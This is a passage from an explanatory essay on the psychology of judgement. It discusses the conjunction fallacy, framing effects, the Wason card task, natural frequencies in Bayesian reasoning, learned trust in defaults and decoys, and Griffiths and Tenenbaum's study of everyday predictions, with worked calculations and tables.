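| Rate from 1 to 9, graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36 |

The bet is the best of these tests because it avoids the word "probable" and because a person who bets on the more plausible story will win less often. If misreading accounts for the whole fall from 85 to 56 per cent, it explains about a third of the original errors, and more than half of the subjects still make a bad bet. The error rate was lower still when Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) paid people a little for the right answer, and it fell again when people could discuss the problem in groups.

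Tversky and Kahneman also tried a bet with real money and no personality sketch. A die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and subjects would win $25 if their chosen sequence appeared. The choices included RGRRR and GRGRRR, where G is green and R is red. The second sequence contains the first, so it can never win when the first loses. Yet 65 per cent of 125 people chose it, presumably because it has a larger share of greens. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply, following another psychologist, that people may have thought they were betting on the number of each colour, in any order. In that case GRGRRR would be the better choice, with a probability of 8 per cent compared with 4 per cent for RGRRR. This is possible, but the instructions specified a sequence on successive rolls, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer offer no evidence that anyone read them differently.

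Their explanation also fits poorly with a further study, in which 103 physicians ranked symptoms by how likely a patient with a given condition, such as a blood clot in the lung, was to have them. On average, 91 per cent ranked a typical symptom combined with a very unusual one, such as shortness of breath with partial paralysis, as more likely than the unusual one alone. The instructions reminded them that a patient could have several of the symptoms. When the researchers asked 62 of the physicians whether they had assumed that a symptom was the patient's only one, 60 said no.

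Tversky and Kahneman proposed a test for telling a fallacy from a misunderstanding. Once someone explains the question, people who misunderstood it will say they knew the right answer all along, while people who committed a fallacy will agree that they made a real error and should have known better. Most of the 24 doctors who discussed their answers in a group were surprised and dismayed, and did not defend them. Students who answered the Linda problem did not usually defend themselves either, but one said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

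### An experiment by both sides

The conjunction rule also applies when nobody compares the two statements. In their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky asked some students how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, and asked others how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The typical estimate was between 13 and 20 for the first group but more than 50 for the second, even though the students were estimating frequencies, which was supposed to make the error disappear.

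Hertwig suspected that subjects were reading "and" differently from the experimenters. If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests include friends who are not colleagues. In the same way, "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, and it is then correct to give a larger estimate for this phrase than for "bank tellers". When he repeated the study in Munich, 30 per cent of those who saw the phrase asked which meaning he intended. The average estimate for it was 337, compared with 132 for bank tellers. For the clearer phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average was 125.

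Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to settle the matter together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The three report the results in Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. Besides "and", they tested "and are", as in "bank tellers and are feminists", which cannot be read as meaning everyone who belongs to either group. Kahneman predicted that people would still give higher estimates for this phrase than for bank tellers alone, and Hertwig predicted that they would not.

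Each person judged only one of the phrases in the table, sometimes along with other categories such as high school teachers. The figures are average estimates out of 100 women like Linda.

| Phrase | With one other category | Alone | With five others, after ranking all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

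In the first experiment, all three conjunctions produced significantly higher estimates than "bank tellers". Kahneman had expected this for "and" and "and are", but both men had thought that "who are" would remove the effect. Hertwig then proposed removing the other category, and only "and" still produced the effect, as he had originally predicted. Kahneman called this result "a complete surprise" and proposed the third experiment, in which people ranked six categories before giving numbers. The effect returned for "and are".

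Each man could therefore explain the experiment he had designed. Kahneman suggested that people think of a typical member when they compare categories, but read a single phrase closely. Hertwig pointed out that adding five categories had lowered the estimates for bank tellers and barely changed those for "and are", so an experimenter might create or remove the effect by choosing what else to put on the page. He accepted that the ambiguity of "and" could not explain much in the first and third experiments. The size of the effect also varied with the person described. A similar sketch of James, a rebellious craftsman who was unlikely to be a Republican, produced no effect in the first experiment.

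The ambiguity of "and" remains a problem for experimenters. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, later found that many people who broke the conjunction rule had not understood the word as logicians do. But the joint study shows that removing the ambiguity does not always remove the effect.

### Do trick questions reveal biases?

One could argue that researchers cannot infer a bias from a situation they designed to mislead people, unless they show that people often meet such situations or should have expected this one. If a prankster saws through the leg of a chair and a hundred visitors sit on it, nobody would say that the visitors have a bias about chairs, because most chairs are sound. One could say the same of the Linda problem, which gives a description that points firmly towards one answer, then asks a question to which the description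 is irrelevant.

There are two replies. First, Tversky and Kahneman themselves said that such problems, like visual illusions, are meant to show how people judge, not how often they err. Second, people get no warning outside the laboratory that a question is a trick. If they also confuse a good story with a likely one there, they will still make bad bets, even if researchers can explain exactly how they misread the question.

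Tversky and Kahneman had evidence from realistic judgements to support the second reply. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely in 1983, and gave an average estimate of 0.14 per cent. Another group judged the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete break in relations, and gave an average of 0.47 per cent. Nobody saw both questions, and neither question included an irrelevant character sketch. The analysts may have read "and" as "leading to", or estimated the chance of a break if Russia invaded. But a planner who relied on these figures would still have prepared too much for the detailed scenario and too little for the others.

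### Half full and half empty

The meaning of a question can also depend on which of two equivalent descriptions the speaker chooses. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are worded differently. Many researchers have taken such effects as clear evidence of irrationality, since the wording does not change the facts.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this reasoning leaves out the speaker. Speakers do not choose between descriptions at random, so a listener may learn different things from two descriptions that are true in exactly the same circumstances. Sher and McKenzie call two frames information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker used.

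Their main example is a glass of water at the halfway mark. In experiments by McKenzie and his colleagues, people were more likely to call a glass half empty if it had been full before, and listeners made the corresponding inference. So although "half empty" and "half full" are logically equivalent, a speaker's choice between them can give a listener information about the glass's history. Suppose, for illustration, that speakers say "half empty" 70 per cent of the time when the glass used to be full, and 40 per cent of the time when it used to be empty. If both histories were equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule someone who hears "half empty" should believe with a probability of 0.64 that the glass used to be full.

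The same idea applies to more practical cases. People like minced beef better when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast the common explanation, that "lean" has pleasant associations, with the possibility that "75% lean" suggests beef is usually fattier than this. A shopper who doesn't know how much fat is normal has good reason to use that hint. Similarly, people rate a medical treatment more highly when they read how many patients survive for five years than when they read how many die. A doctor who mentions survival may be telling the patient that the treatment does well compared with the alternatives. In their review, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) treat framing effects in general as sensible responses to messages that convey different information.

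This explanation works only if the listener could reasonably think the speaker chose the words for a reason. If the listener knows that a coin toss decided the wording, or has seen both descriptions, they can infer nothing from the choice of frame, and any effect that remains needs another explanation. The inference must also be relevant to the decision. For example, a listener who infers that a glass used to be full has no reason to pay less for the water in it.

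Tversky and Kahneman's most famous framing problem, from 1981, is harder to explain this way. A disease will kill 600 people if nobody acts. One programme will save 200 of them, and another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Given this version, 72 per cent of people chose the first programme. When other people read that 400 would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die, only 22 per cent chose the first. Each version describes both programmes in the same terms and states all the probabilities, so the wording gives no obvious clue about which is better. A listener might still take "200 people will be saved" as a recommendation.

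Another suggestion is that people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better in that version. In 2014 David Mandel found that the effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". But two years later Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin still found an effect after removing the ambiguity. What the words convey therefore does not explain some of the difference between the two versions. Simple gambles raise the same difficulty. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) give the example of a "90% chance of winning" and a "10% chance of losing", where the numbers already give a player most of the necessary information.

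People's own opinions give only weak support to the charge of irrationality. According to *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025), recent studies suggest that people often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames, and that hearing arguments for and against has little effect on their views. By Tversky and Kahneman's test, a response is a fallacy only if people recognise the error when someone explains it. The dismayed doctors' answers met this test, but these responses to framing do not. However, some people may fail to recognise a real error even after an explanation.

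### Four cards

In the 1960s Peter Wason gave people a task that seems to require only logic. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so the normative answer is A and 7. Turning over the 4 can't reveal a violation, because the rule allows any letter on its back. Yet of 128 people in early experiments, 59 chose A and 4, 42 chose only A, and 5 chose A and 7.

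In 1994 the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people treat the task as an inquiry into a general rule, with the cards as a small sample of a much larger world. To find out whether a certain mushroom causes a rash, for example, you could talk to someone who has eaten it (the A card), someone who has not (K), someone with a rash (4) or someone without one (7). The person who has eaten it is the obvious first choice. After that, most people would rather ask someone with a rash what they ate than question the many people without one.

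Oaksford and Chater made this precise by calculating how much each card should reduce a person's uncertainty. If a hypothesis has probability *P*, the uncertainty in bits is

*H* = −*P* log₂ *P* − (1 − *P*) log₂ (1 − *P*)

Uncertainty about the hypothesis is 1 bit when it is as likely to be true as false, and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain from turning a card is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the person sees the other side.

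Suppose that the mushroom either always causes the rash or has nothing to do with it, and that both hypotheses are equally likely. One person in ten has eaten it, and one in ten gets the rash for other reasons. If you ask someone who has eaten it, the chance that they have the rash is 0.55, the average of 1 and 0.1. If they have it, the probability that the mushroom causes the rash rises to 0.91, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty. If they don't, which has a chance of 0.45, the mushroom doesn't cause the rash and no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.44, or 0.24 bits, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.24, or 0.76 bits.

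The table gives the results for all four people, first with these numbers and then with both proportions raised from 10 to 80 per cent.

| Person | Matching card | Gain in bits, both 10% | Gain in bits, both 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate the mushroom | A | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Has a rash | 4 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| Has no rash | 7 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Did not eat it | K | 0 | 0 |

When both properties are rare, the most informative cards are the A and the 4, which people usually choose. When both are common, the best cards are the A and the 7, the logically correct choice. Choosing the A and the 4 could therefore be a good strategy for investigating rare events, even though it is supposed to be a failure of logic.

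Oaksford and Chater's theory does not make the usual answer correct in Wason's task, because the rule there concerns only the four cards on the table. Turning over the 4 therefore reveals nothing about whether the rule is true, however rare vowels are. The theory also works only if people ignore the actual frequencies of vowels and even numbers. If a fifth of letters are vowels and half of numbers are even, the expected information gain is 0.11 bits for the 7 but only 0.02 for the 4. Oaksford and Chater therefore have to assume that people treat the properties in a rule as rare unless they have a strong reason not to. McKenzie and his colleagues provided some support for this in 2001, when they found that people tend to phrase "if-then" hypotheses in terms of rare events.

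Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered a rival explanation, that people choose the cards that seem relevant, meaning those they expect to affect their beliefs most for the least effort. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, replied that their own measure explains what makes a card relevant. Their theory's more distinctive prediction is that people should choose the 7 more often, and the 4 less often, as the properties become more common.

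Tests of this prediction have had mixed results. In 1994 Kris Kirby found that people chose the equivalent of the 7 more often when the first property in the rule was more common. In 1999 Klaus Oberauer and his colleagues found only a weak match with the theory when they used properties of large and small groups, and the predicted changes did not appear when they taught people the frequencies through experience. Oaksford and Moyra Wakefield responded in 2003 by showing people the cards one at a time, in numbers that reflected the frequencies, and this time the choices changed as predicted. People can apparently take rarity into account when they see it this way, but in the usual task they see only four cards and learn nothing about any others.

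## Described numbers and experienced events

Someone can learn that a coin is biased by reading that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time, or by watching a hundred tosses. Psychologists call the first description and the second experience. Most of the problems in the dispute over rationality use description. In one, subjects read that 85 per cent of a city's cabs were green. If people judge better from experience, their answers to written problems may be a poor guide to how they judge when nobody gives them the figures.

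### From poker chips to written problems

To find out when description became dominant, Lejarraga and Hertwig examined the methods of 604 experiments. The earliest 163 came from Peterson and Beach's favourable review of 1967. The table compares these with the 30 experiments in the four articles from 1971 to 1973 that Tversky and Kahneman drew on in 1974.

| Feature of the experiments | 1967 review | Tversky and Kahneman |
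|---|---|---|
| Subjects could see real objects, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| Subjects received feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Subjects could practise | 40% | 7% |
| The problem was about people rather than objects | 3% | 78% |
| Median number of responses per subject | 77.5 | 3 |

Written problems then became the norm in experiments on Bayesian reasoning, the conjunction rule, anchoring and framing, and most researchers offered neither practice nor feedback. The median number of responses ranged from 4.5 for framing to 16 for the conjunction rule. These topics were central to the heuristics and biases programme, so they do not show how all research on judgement was done.

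The change was convenient because written questions needed no laboratory, and Kahneman could analyse each morning the answers that students had given the day before. Edwards, who had begun the work with poker chips, hoped that the new approach was a fad. In 1983 he wrote that he was "ashamed" of his part in starting it, and complained that psychologists had ignored Brunswik. But Edwards's own experiments with bags of chips were not typical of everyday life either.

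The contrast in the table does not prove that written problems caused the harsher verdict on human judgement. Rewards were about equally common in both groups of experiments, so they cannot explain it, but much else changed. The results are also hard to compare, because Edwards plotted long series of estimates from each of five people, whereas Kahneman and Tversky reported the median of single answers from groups of about 56. Random error may also have contributed, because it pulls estimates towards the middle of the scale, which can look like conservatism in one problem and base-rate neglect in another. Better evidence comes from experiments that give people the same problem both as described numbers and as experienced events.

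### Reading the statistics or seeing the patients

In 2017 the psychologists Armstrong and Spaniol told 80 younger and 80 older adults about screening tests for two invented diseases. Some read the statistics, and others watched a slideshow of representative patients. They then judged how likely a person with a given test result was to have the disease. Errors were about five times larger among those who had read the statistics.

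Lejarraga and Hertwig also report a study by Christin Schulze and Hertwig, in which adults gave the correct posterior in 18 per cent of their responses after reading the figures and in 79 per cent after experiencing the events. Children also took part, and *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions* (Schulze and Hertwig, 2021) reports that those who experienced the events did better than adults who read about them.

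An obvious objection is that the experienced version is just easier. Schulze and Hertwig reply that this only redescribes the result unless one can say which mental step has become easier. In the slideshow, that step is the calculation. Someone who has watched the patients go by can recall how many tested positive and how many of those were ill, then divide the second number by the first, without having to combine a prior with a likelihood. Edwards's subjects also saw their evidence one piece at a time, but they still had to combine it, and their estimates were too cautious. Experience seems to help most when it supplies the answer almost directly.

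Learning a base rate doesn't guarantee that people will use it well, either. In a 1980 study by Melvin Manis and colleagues, people looked at photographs and predicted whether each person supported the use of seat belts. Those who received feedback learned that 80 per cent did, and predicted support about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for those without feedback. The first group were probability matching, as in the experiment with two lights. If the photographs gave no clue, they would have been right more often by predicting support every time.

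Experience can also mislead people, because they rarely have enough of it. Suppose they can choose between €4 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of paying €50, which is worth €5 on average. Someone who learns about the gamble by trying it seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the prize, in which case they will sensibly take the €4. Whether an experimenter counts that choice as a mistake depends on whether they score it against the true probabilities or against what the person saw.

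In 2018 Dirk Wulff and his colleagues combined the results of many experiments on gambles. When people read the probabilities, a median of 55 per cent of choices went to the option with the higher expected value. Among people who sampled the gambles instead, 66 per cent of those who had seen every possible outcome chose the option that had paid more on average in their own sample. The figure was higher, at 89 per cent, among those who had missed at least one outcome and so had less complete information. In choices from experience, people tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are, the reverse of what they do with stated probabilities.

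### The mammography problem in percentages and counts

Some written problems come closer to experience than others. Recall the mammography problem, with its base rate of 1 per cent and positive tests for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of the others. To find the probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer, one has to

1. subtract 0.01 from 1 to get the share of women without cancer, 0.99
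2. multiply 0.01 by 0.80 to get the share who have cancer and test positive, 0.008
3. multiply 0.99 by 0.096 to get the share who test positive without cancer, 0.095
4. add the two shares of positive tests to get 0.103
5. divide 0.008 by 0.103 to get 0.078.

Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. How many of the women who test positive have cancer?

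8 / (8 + 95) = 8 / 103 = 0.078

Whoever wrote the problem has already done the subtraction and both multiplications, so the reader only has to add and divide. The reader can also ignore the base rate of 10 in 1,000, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) showed in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* that such counts, called natural frequencies, make Bayesian reasoning computationally simpler.

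Counts do not have this advantage if they leave out the base rate. One could also write that 80 of every 100 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of every 1,000 women without it. Someone who treated these women as a single group would divide 80 by 176 and get 45 per cent, nearly six times the right answer. To avoid this error, the reader still has to use the base rate and do the multiplications.

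Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 8 per cent of physicians came close to the right answer when the problem was given in probabilities, and 46 per cent when it was given in frequencies. The results were less impressive in a meta-analysis of 20 years of research by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, which Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) cite in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. About 4 per cent of people solved such problems when they read probabilities, and only about 24 per cent when they read natural frequencies.

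The success rate with natural frequencies also varies widely. Almost 90 per cent of one group of highly numerate students solved a short problem about red and green apples. In another study, midwives read natural frequencies about screening for Down's syndrome, a subject central to their work, and none answered correctly. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were good with numbers.

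Wording explains some of the variation. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 people. In one of their problems, 15 of every 10,000 pregnant women are carrying a child with Down's syndrome. The test is positive for 12 of these 15 women and for 799 of the other 9,985, so 12 of the 811 women who test positive, or about 1.5 per cent, are carrying a child with the syndrome. The usual wording describes each group in a separate, rather tangled sentence. The researchers simplified the sentences, tied each number clearly to its group, and introduced the 799 with the words "In addition to those 12 women", as a cue to add the two numbers. Natural frequencies produced more correct answers than probabilities only when the wording was improved. Earlier researchers often changed the wording and the format together,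 so some of the effects they attributed to format may have come from clearer sentences.

The right answer to the mammography problem is 0.078 in either format, though the format can help explain why people answer 0.80. People also meet percentages outside the laboratory, in weather forecasts and in the leaflets that come with medicines. For rare conditions, experience cannot replace written figures. At 15 cases in 10,000, a midwife would see about 670 pregnancies for every child with Down's syndrome, so she could work for years without learning what a positive test means.

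### Counts or subsets?

Psychologists have two main explanations of why natural frequencies help. According to the ecological explanation, people and their ancestors learned about the world by meeting cases one at a time and keeping a rough count, so the mind works best with information in that form. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compare the mind to a pocket calculator, which can multiply, but not if the numbers are entered as Roman numerals. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby go further, proposing that evolution produced mental mechanisms that take in frequencies and give out frequencies.

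According to the nested-sets explanation, natural frequencies help because they show how the groups fit together. A reader can see that the 8 women with positive tests are among the 10 with cancer, who are among the 1,000. Any format that makes these subsets equally clear should help just as much, even if it contains no counts of people or events.

Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez tested this in 2001 with problems stated as chances. In the mammography problem, for example, one could write that a woman has 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, and that 8 of these 10 chances go with a positive test. This wording describes a single woman instead of counting women, but such formats also improved people's answers. The result favours the nested-sets explanation, although a defender of the ecological explanation could reply that people treat 10 chances much as they would treat 10 women.

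In 2000 Laura Macchi used counts that hide the base rate, but worded the problem so that readers could tell which group each number was part of. With that wording, natural frequencies no longer had an advantage. However, Sirota and colleagues point out that Macchi gave the base rate itself as a count, such as 10 out of 100, which may have prompted people to work out the natural frequencies themselves.

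If people process natural frequencies automatically, differences in how carefully they think should have little effect on who reasons correctly. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer found in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?* that such differences do predict who reasons correctly. This result, like Chapman and Liu's finding about numeracy, is some evidence against a special mechanism that evolved to handle frequencies. Both results are compatible with the more modest claim that natural frequencies save the reader some arithmetic, because people still need some skill to do the rest.

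Most experiments cannot separate the two explanations because they overlap so much. Natural frequencies always display the subsets, and a slideshow of patients shows cases in sequence while also making it easy to see which positive tests belong to ill people. The evidence supports the claim that both explanations share, that people do better when they can see the relevant groups and have less to calculate. It gives little reason to think that counts help in any other way.

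Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) argue in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* that format also leaves much unexplained. They begin with the few people who solve the problems without help when the numbers are given as probabilities. Training studies show that people can learn to do this and remember how, and diagrams also help. Fenwick and colleagues suggest that people acquire a range of methods and learn through practice which one suits a problem, much as chess players and radiologists do. On this view, natural frequencies are an aid for beginners, and neither of the older explanations has to be wrong.

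Their article is a review and a research plan, so it does not settle how much expertise matters. Their data on mathematically trained people, who apparently do well even on difficult probability problems, are still in preparation. Comparing experts with beginners also won't show whether training made the experts good at such problems or people who were already good at them chose the training. The training studies are better evidence on that point.

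### Learning what a default is worth

Feedback may also change how people respond to features of a choice that seem irrelevant. Suppose a shop sells a cheap kettle and a more expensive one that lasts longer. Adding a third kettle that costs more than the second but wears out sooner can make people more likely to buy the second. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and the third kettle a decoy. Theories of rational choice usually treat the effect as an error, because an option that nobody should want has changed the choice between the other two. People are also more likely to choose an option if it is already selected for them as the default.

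Attempts to reproduce the decoy and default effects have sometimes failed or found the reverse. In *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025) suggest that this may be because a decoy or default works as a cue in Brunswik's sense, which people would follow more when it has pointed them to good options before.

To test this, the researchers recruited participants online and asked them to choose one of three geometric shapes on each of 40 trials. Each shape had a price, and the participant earned points equal to the shape's area minus its price. After every choice, the screen showed what all three shapes would have paid. The points were worth money, and participants earned £2.85 on average. They could in principle find the best shape every time by judging the areas and subtracting the prices.

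The final sample had 302 people in the decoy condition, 306 in the default condition and 301 in a comparison condition, in which the cue was a particular shape, such as a square. For each participant, the researchers randomly set how often the cue pointed to the best option. They did not mention the cue, so people had to learn its value from the feedback.

This probability applied to 28 of the 40 trials. The other 12 were neutral trials, mixed in at random and unmarked on the screen. In these, the default or the special shape was equally likely to be the best, second-best or worst, and the option with a decoy was equally likely to be the best or second-best. The researchers measured the effects only on the neutral trials, so that everyone faced the same kind of test.

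In all three conditions, people followed the cue more often if it had been right more often. The coefficients were 0.129 for the decoy, 0.158 for the default and 0.221 for the shape. For example, if the default's accuracy so far was 10 percentage points higher, people were about 1.6 percentage points more likely to choose it. The table uses the researchers' regression results to estimate how often people would choose the option that the cue favoured on a neutral trial. By chance, the decoy would be right half the time and the other cues a third of the time.

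| Cue | If it had never been right | If it had been right at chance | If it had always been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 48% | 54% | 61% |
| Default | 28% | 34% | 44% |
| Shape | 27% | 34% | 49% |

A person who ignored the default would choose it on a third of the neutral trials. When the default had been right only as often as chance, people chose it almost exactly that often, so on average it had no effect. The decoy still had a slight effect when it had been right only as often as chance. If it had none, people would have chosen the option it favoured about half the time. When the cues had been wrong more often than chance, their effects seemed to reverse, though Forsgren and colleagues describe this result as less clear.

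Even when the default had always been right, participants chose it at a rate only about 10 percentage points above a third, probably because they could also judge the shapes directly. This extra trust was a mistake on the neutral trials, where the default gave no information. But it came from a habit that had been useful on most of the other trials, and participants could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. An experimenter who saw only the neutral trials would have recorded a bias without seeing why people had it.

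These results suggest caution about experiments that ask each person a single question and give no feedback. Such experiments may correctly measure people's first responses but cannot show what people will do after many similar choices. A default that repeatedly leads people to a poor option may lose its influence, which matters to governments and companies that use defaults to steer behaviour.

This does not show that the effects found in one-shot experiments are false, or that people learned them from everyday life. Forsgren and colleagues say that their findings do not refute earlier explanations. They combined neutral trials from the whole session, so they did not isolate the first choice people made before any feedback. They also did not measure how good the defaults in the participants' own lives had been. Someone may keep the pension plan their employer selected because defaults are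 usually sensible, because the employer's choice looks like advice, or because changing it is a nuisance. To find out whether trust in defaults is justified outside the laboratory, researchers would have to measure how often everyday defaults are the best option for the people who accept them.

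## Baselines built from measured everyday frequencies

It is hard to measure how good people's everyday defaults are, but public records show how long people live, how much films earn and how long cakes need in the oven. Researchers can build an ecological prior from such records, meaning a prior that matches the frequencies in some everyday environment. They can then compare people's answers with a Bayes-optimal baseline, which is the response that does best on average given that prior, the likelihood and the payoff.

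This approach comes from rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson set out in a 1990 book. The researcher states what a mental system is for, builds a formal model of its environment and assumes as little as possible about its limits. The researcher then works out which behaviour would best achieve the goal and compares it with what people do. Anderson (1991) explains in *Is human cognition adaptive?* that the predictions come from the statistical structure of the environment rather than from an assumed structure of the mind. In one application, he and Lael Schooler found that the longer a word has been absent from newspaper headlines, the less likely it is to appear the next day. Its chance of appearing falls in much the same way as people's memory for a word they have not used.

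The last step of rational analysis is to revise the model and try again if the predictions fail. Critics therefore suspect that researchers can choose the assumptions to fit the behaviour. A prior taken from public records is harder to adjust in this way.

### Predicting a total from a part

The best-known study of this kind is Griffiths and Tenenbaum's *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006). They asked students to imagine, for example, hearing that a film had taken $10 million so far, without knowing how long it had been running, and to predict its total takings. In another question, a friend quotes a favourite line of poetry and says it is line 5, and the student predicts the poem's length. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked for intuitions rather than complicated calculations.

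One group of 208 undergraduates answered questions about five quantities, and another group of 142 answered questions about a partly different set. Each student saw only one version of each question, with one of five starting amounts. In the film question, for example, the film had taken $1, $6, $10, $40 or $100 million. Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the median answer for each amount with the Bayes-optimal prediction.

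| Quantity | Source of the prior | Answers analysed | Median answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's life spans | Life table | 197 | Matched the baseline |
| Film takings | 5,302 films | 174 | Matched |
| Film running times | 233 top-ten films | 136 | Matched |
| Poem lengths | 1,000 poems | 197 | Matched |
| Time in the US House of Representatives | 2,150 members | 130 | Matched |
| Baking times for cakes | 619 recipes | 126 | Close |
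| Reigns of pharaohs | 126 pharaohs | 191 | Right pattern, but too high |
| Time on hold on the telephone | No agreed figures | 158 | No baseline |

A ninth question asked how long a marriage would last. It produced no usable medians because 52 per cent of the students answered "forever", roughly the proportion of marriages that do not end in divorce.

### Why the best guess differs

Let *t* be the amount so far and *T* the unknown total. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that the student is equally likely to come across an event at any point in its course. If a man will live to 80, the chance of meeting him in any particular year of his life is 1 in 80. The likelihood is therefore 1/*T* for any total of at least *t*, and zero for smaller totals. By Bayes' rule,

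posterior for *T* ∝ prior for *T* × 1/*T*

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The prediction is the median of the posterior, so the true total is equally likely to be higher or lower.

Film takings roughly follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts. The prior is proportional to *T*^(−*g*), and a larger *g* makes huge totals rarer. Multiplying by 1/*T* gives a posterior proportional to *T*^(−*g*−1), and the probability that the total exceeds some value *x* is then (*t*/*x*)^*g*. Setting this to one-half gives

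best guess = 2^(1/*g*) × *t*

For films, *g* is about 1.7 and the multiplier is about 1.5. A film that has taken $40 million should therefore end with about $60 million, and one that has taken $6 million with about $9 million.

The reigns of pharaohs roughly follow an Erlang distribution, which rises from zero to a peak and then falls away exponentially. The prior is proportional to *T* exp(−*T*/*b*), where *b* sets the typical length. Here the 1/*T* cancels the *T* and leaves exp(−*T*/*b*). The probability that the reign exceeds *x* years is exp(−(*x* − *t*)/*b*), so

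best guess = *t* + *b* ln 2

With *b* at 9.34, this adds about 6.5 years however long the pharaoh has already ruled.

Life spans roughly follow a bell-shaped curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The best guess at a man's life span has no simple formula, but a computer can find it. For a young man, the guess is slightly below the mean, because the factor 1/*T* gives more weight to shorter lives. As his age approaches the mean, the guess rises and stays somewhat above his age.

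The table applies the three rules to the same starting numbers.

| Amount so far | Film takings ($ million) | Pharaoh's reign (years) | Life span (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 16.5 | 71 |
| 20 | 30 | 26.5 | 71 |
| 40 | 60 | 46.5 | 72 |
| 80 | 120 | 86.5 | 88 |

A person who used one rule of thumb for everything, such as adding half, would produce the same column of predictions for every kind of quantity and would predict that a child of 10 will die at 15. The astrophysicist Richard Gott had proposed a prior for cases where one knows nothing about the kind of event. This prior is a power law with *g* equal to 1, so the prediction is always double the amount so far, and a man of 83 is predicted to live to 166. The students' predictions followed a different pattern for each kind of quantity, as they should if people know how each one varies. This is stronger evidence than accuracy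 on a single quantity, which a rule of thumb could also produce by luck.

### Where the students were wrong

The students predicted reigns that were too long, but their predictions followed the right pattern. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned. The median answer was 30 years, but the typical reign in the records was only about 16. A prior based on the undergraduates' answer adds 12.4 years to the reign so far, compared with 6.5 for a prior based on the records, and its results closely matched the first group's predictions. The students therefore seem to have combined a false belief with the evidence in the right way. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students thought of modern monarchs and did not allow enough for the shorter lives of ancient Egyptians.

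Waiting times are weaker evidence because the prior came from the students' own answers. Researchers disagree about how long people wait in queues, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum worked backwards from those answers and found that a power law with *g* equal to 2.43 fitted best. Under this power law, a caller who has been on hold for 3 minutes would expect to wait 4 in total, and one who has been on hold for 23 would expect about 31. The fit may show what the students believed about waiting times, but it cannot show that those beliefs were right.

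Each median came from only about 25 to 40 answers, so the study could have missed modest errors even where the medians matched the baseline. Griffiths and Tenenbaum nevertheless conclude that their results are inconsistent with the claim that people judge by heuristics that ignore priors. That is reasonable for these questions. But the students were not given base rates and relied on what they already knew, so the study does not show that people would correctly use the 15 per cent in the taxicab problem.

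### Assumptions in the baseline

Even with a measured prior, the best guess depends on an assumption about how the evidence arose. Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the likelihood 1/*T* for simplicity, but people may be more likely to come across large or long-lasting things. If that chance is proportional to the total *T*, it cancels the 1/*T*, and the posterior is just the prior with every total below the observed value *t* removed. For a man of 18, the best guess of his lifespan then rises only from 71 to 75. For a film that has taken $40 million, the best guess of its total takings rises from $60 million to about $106 million.

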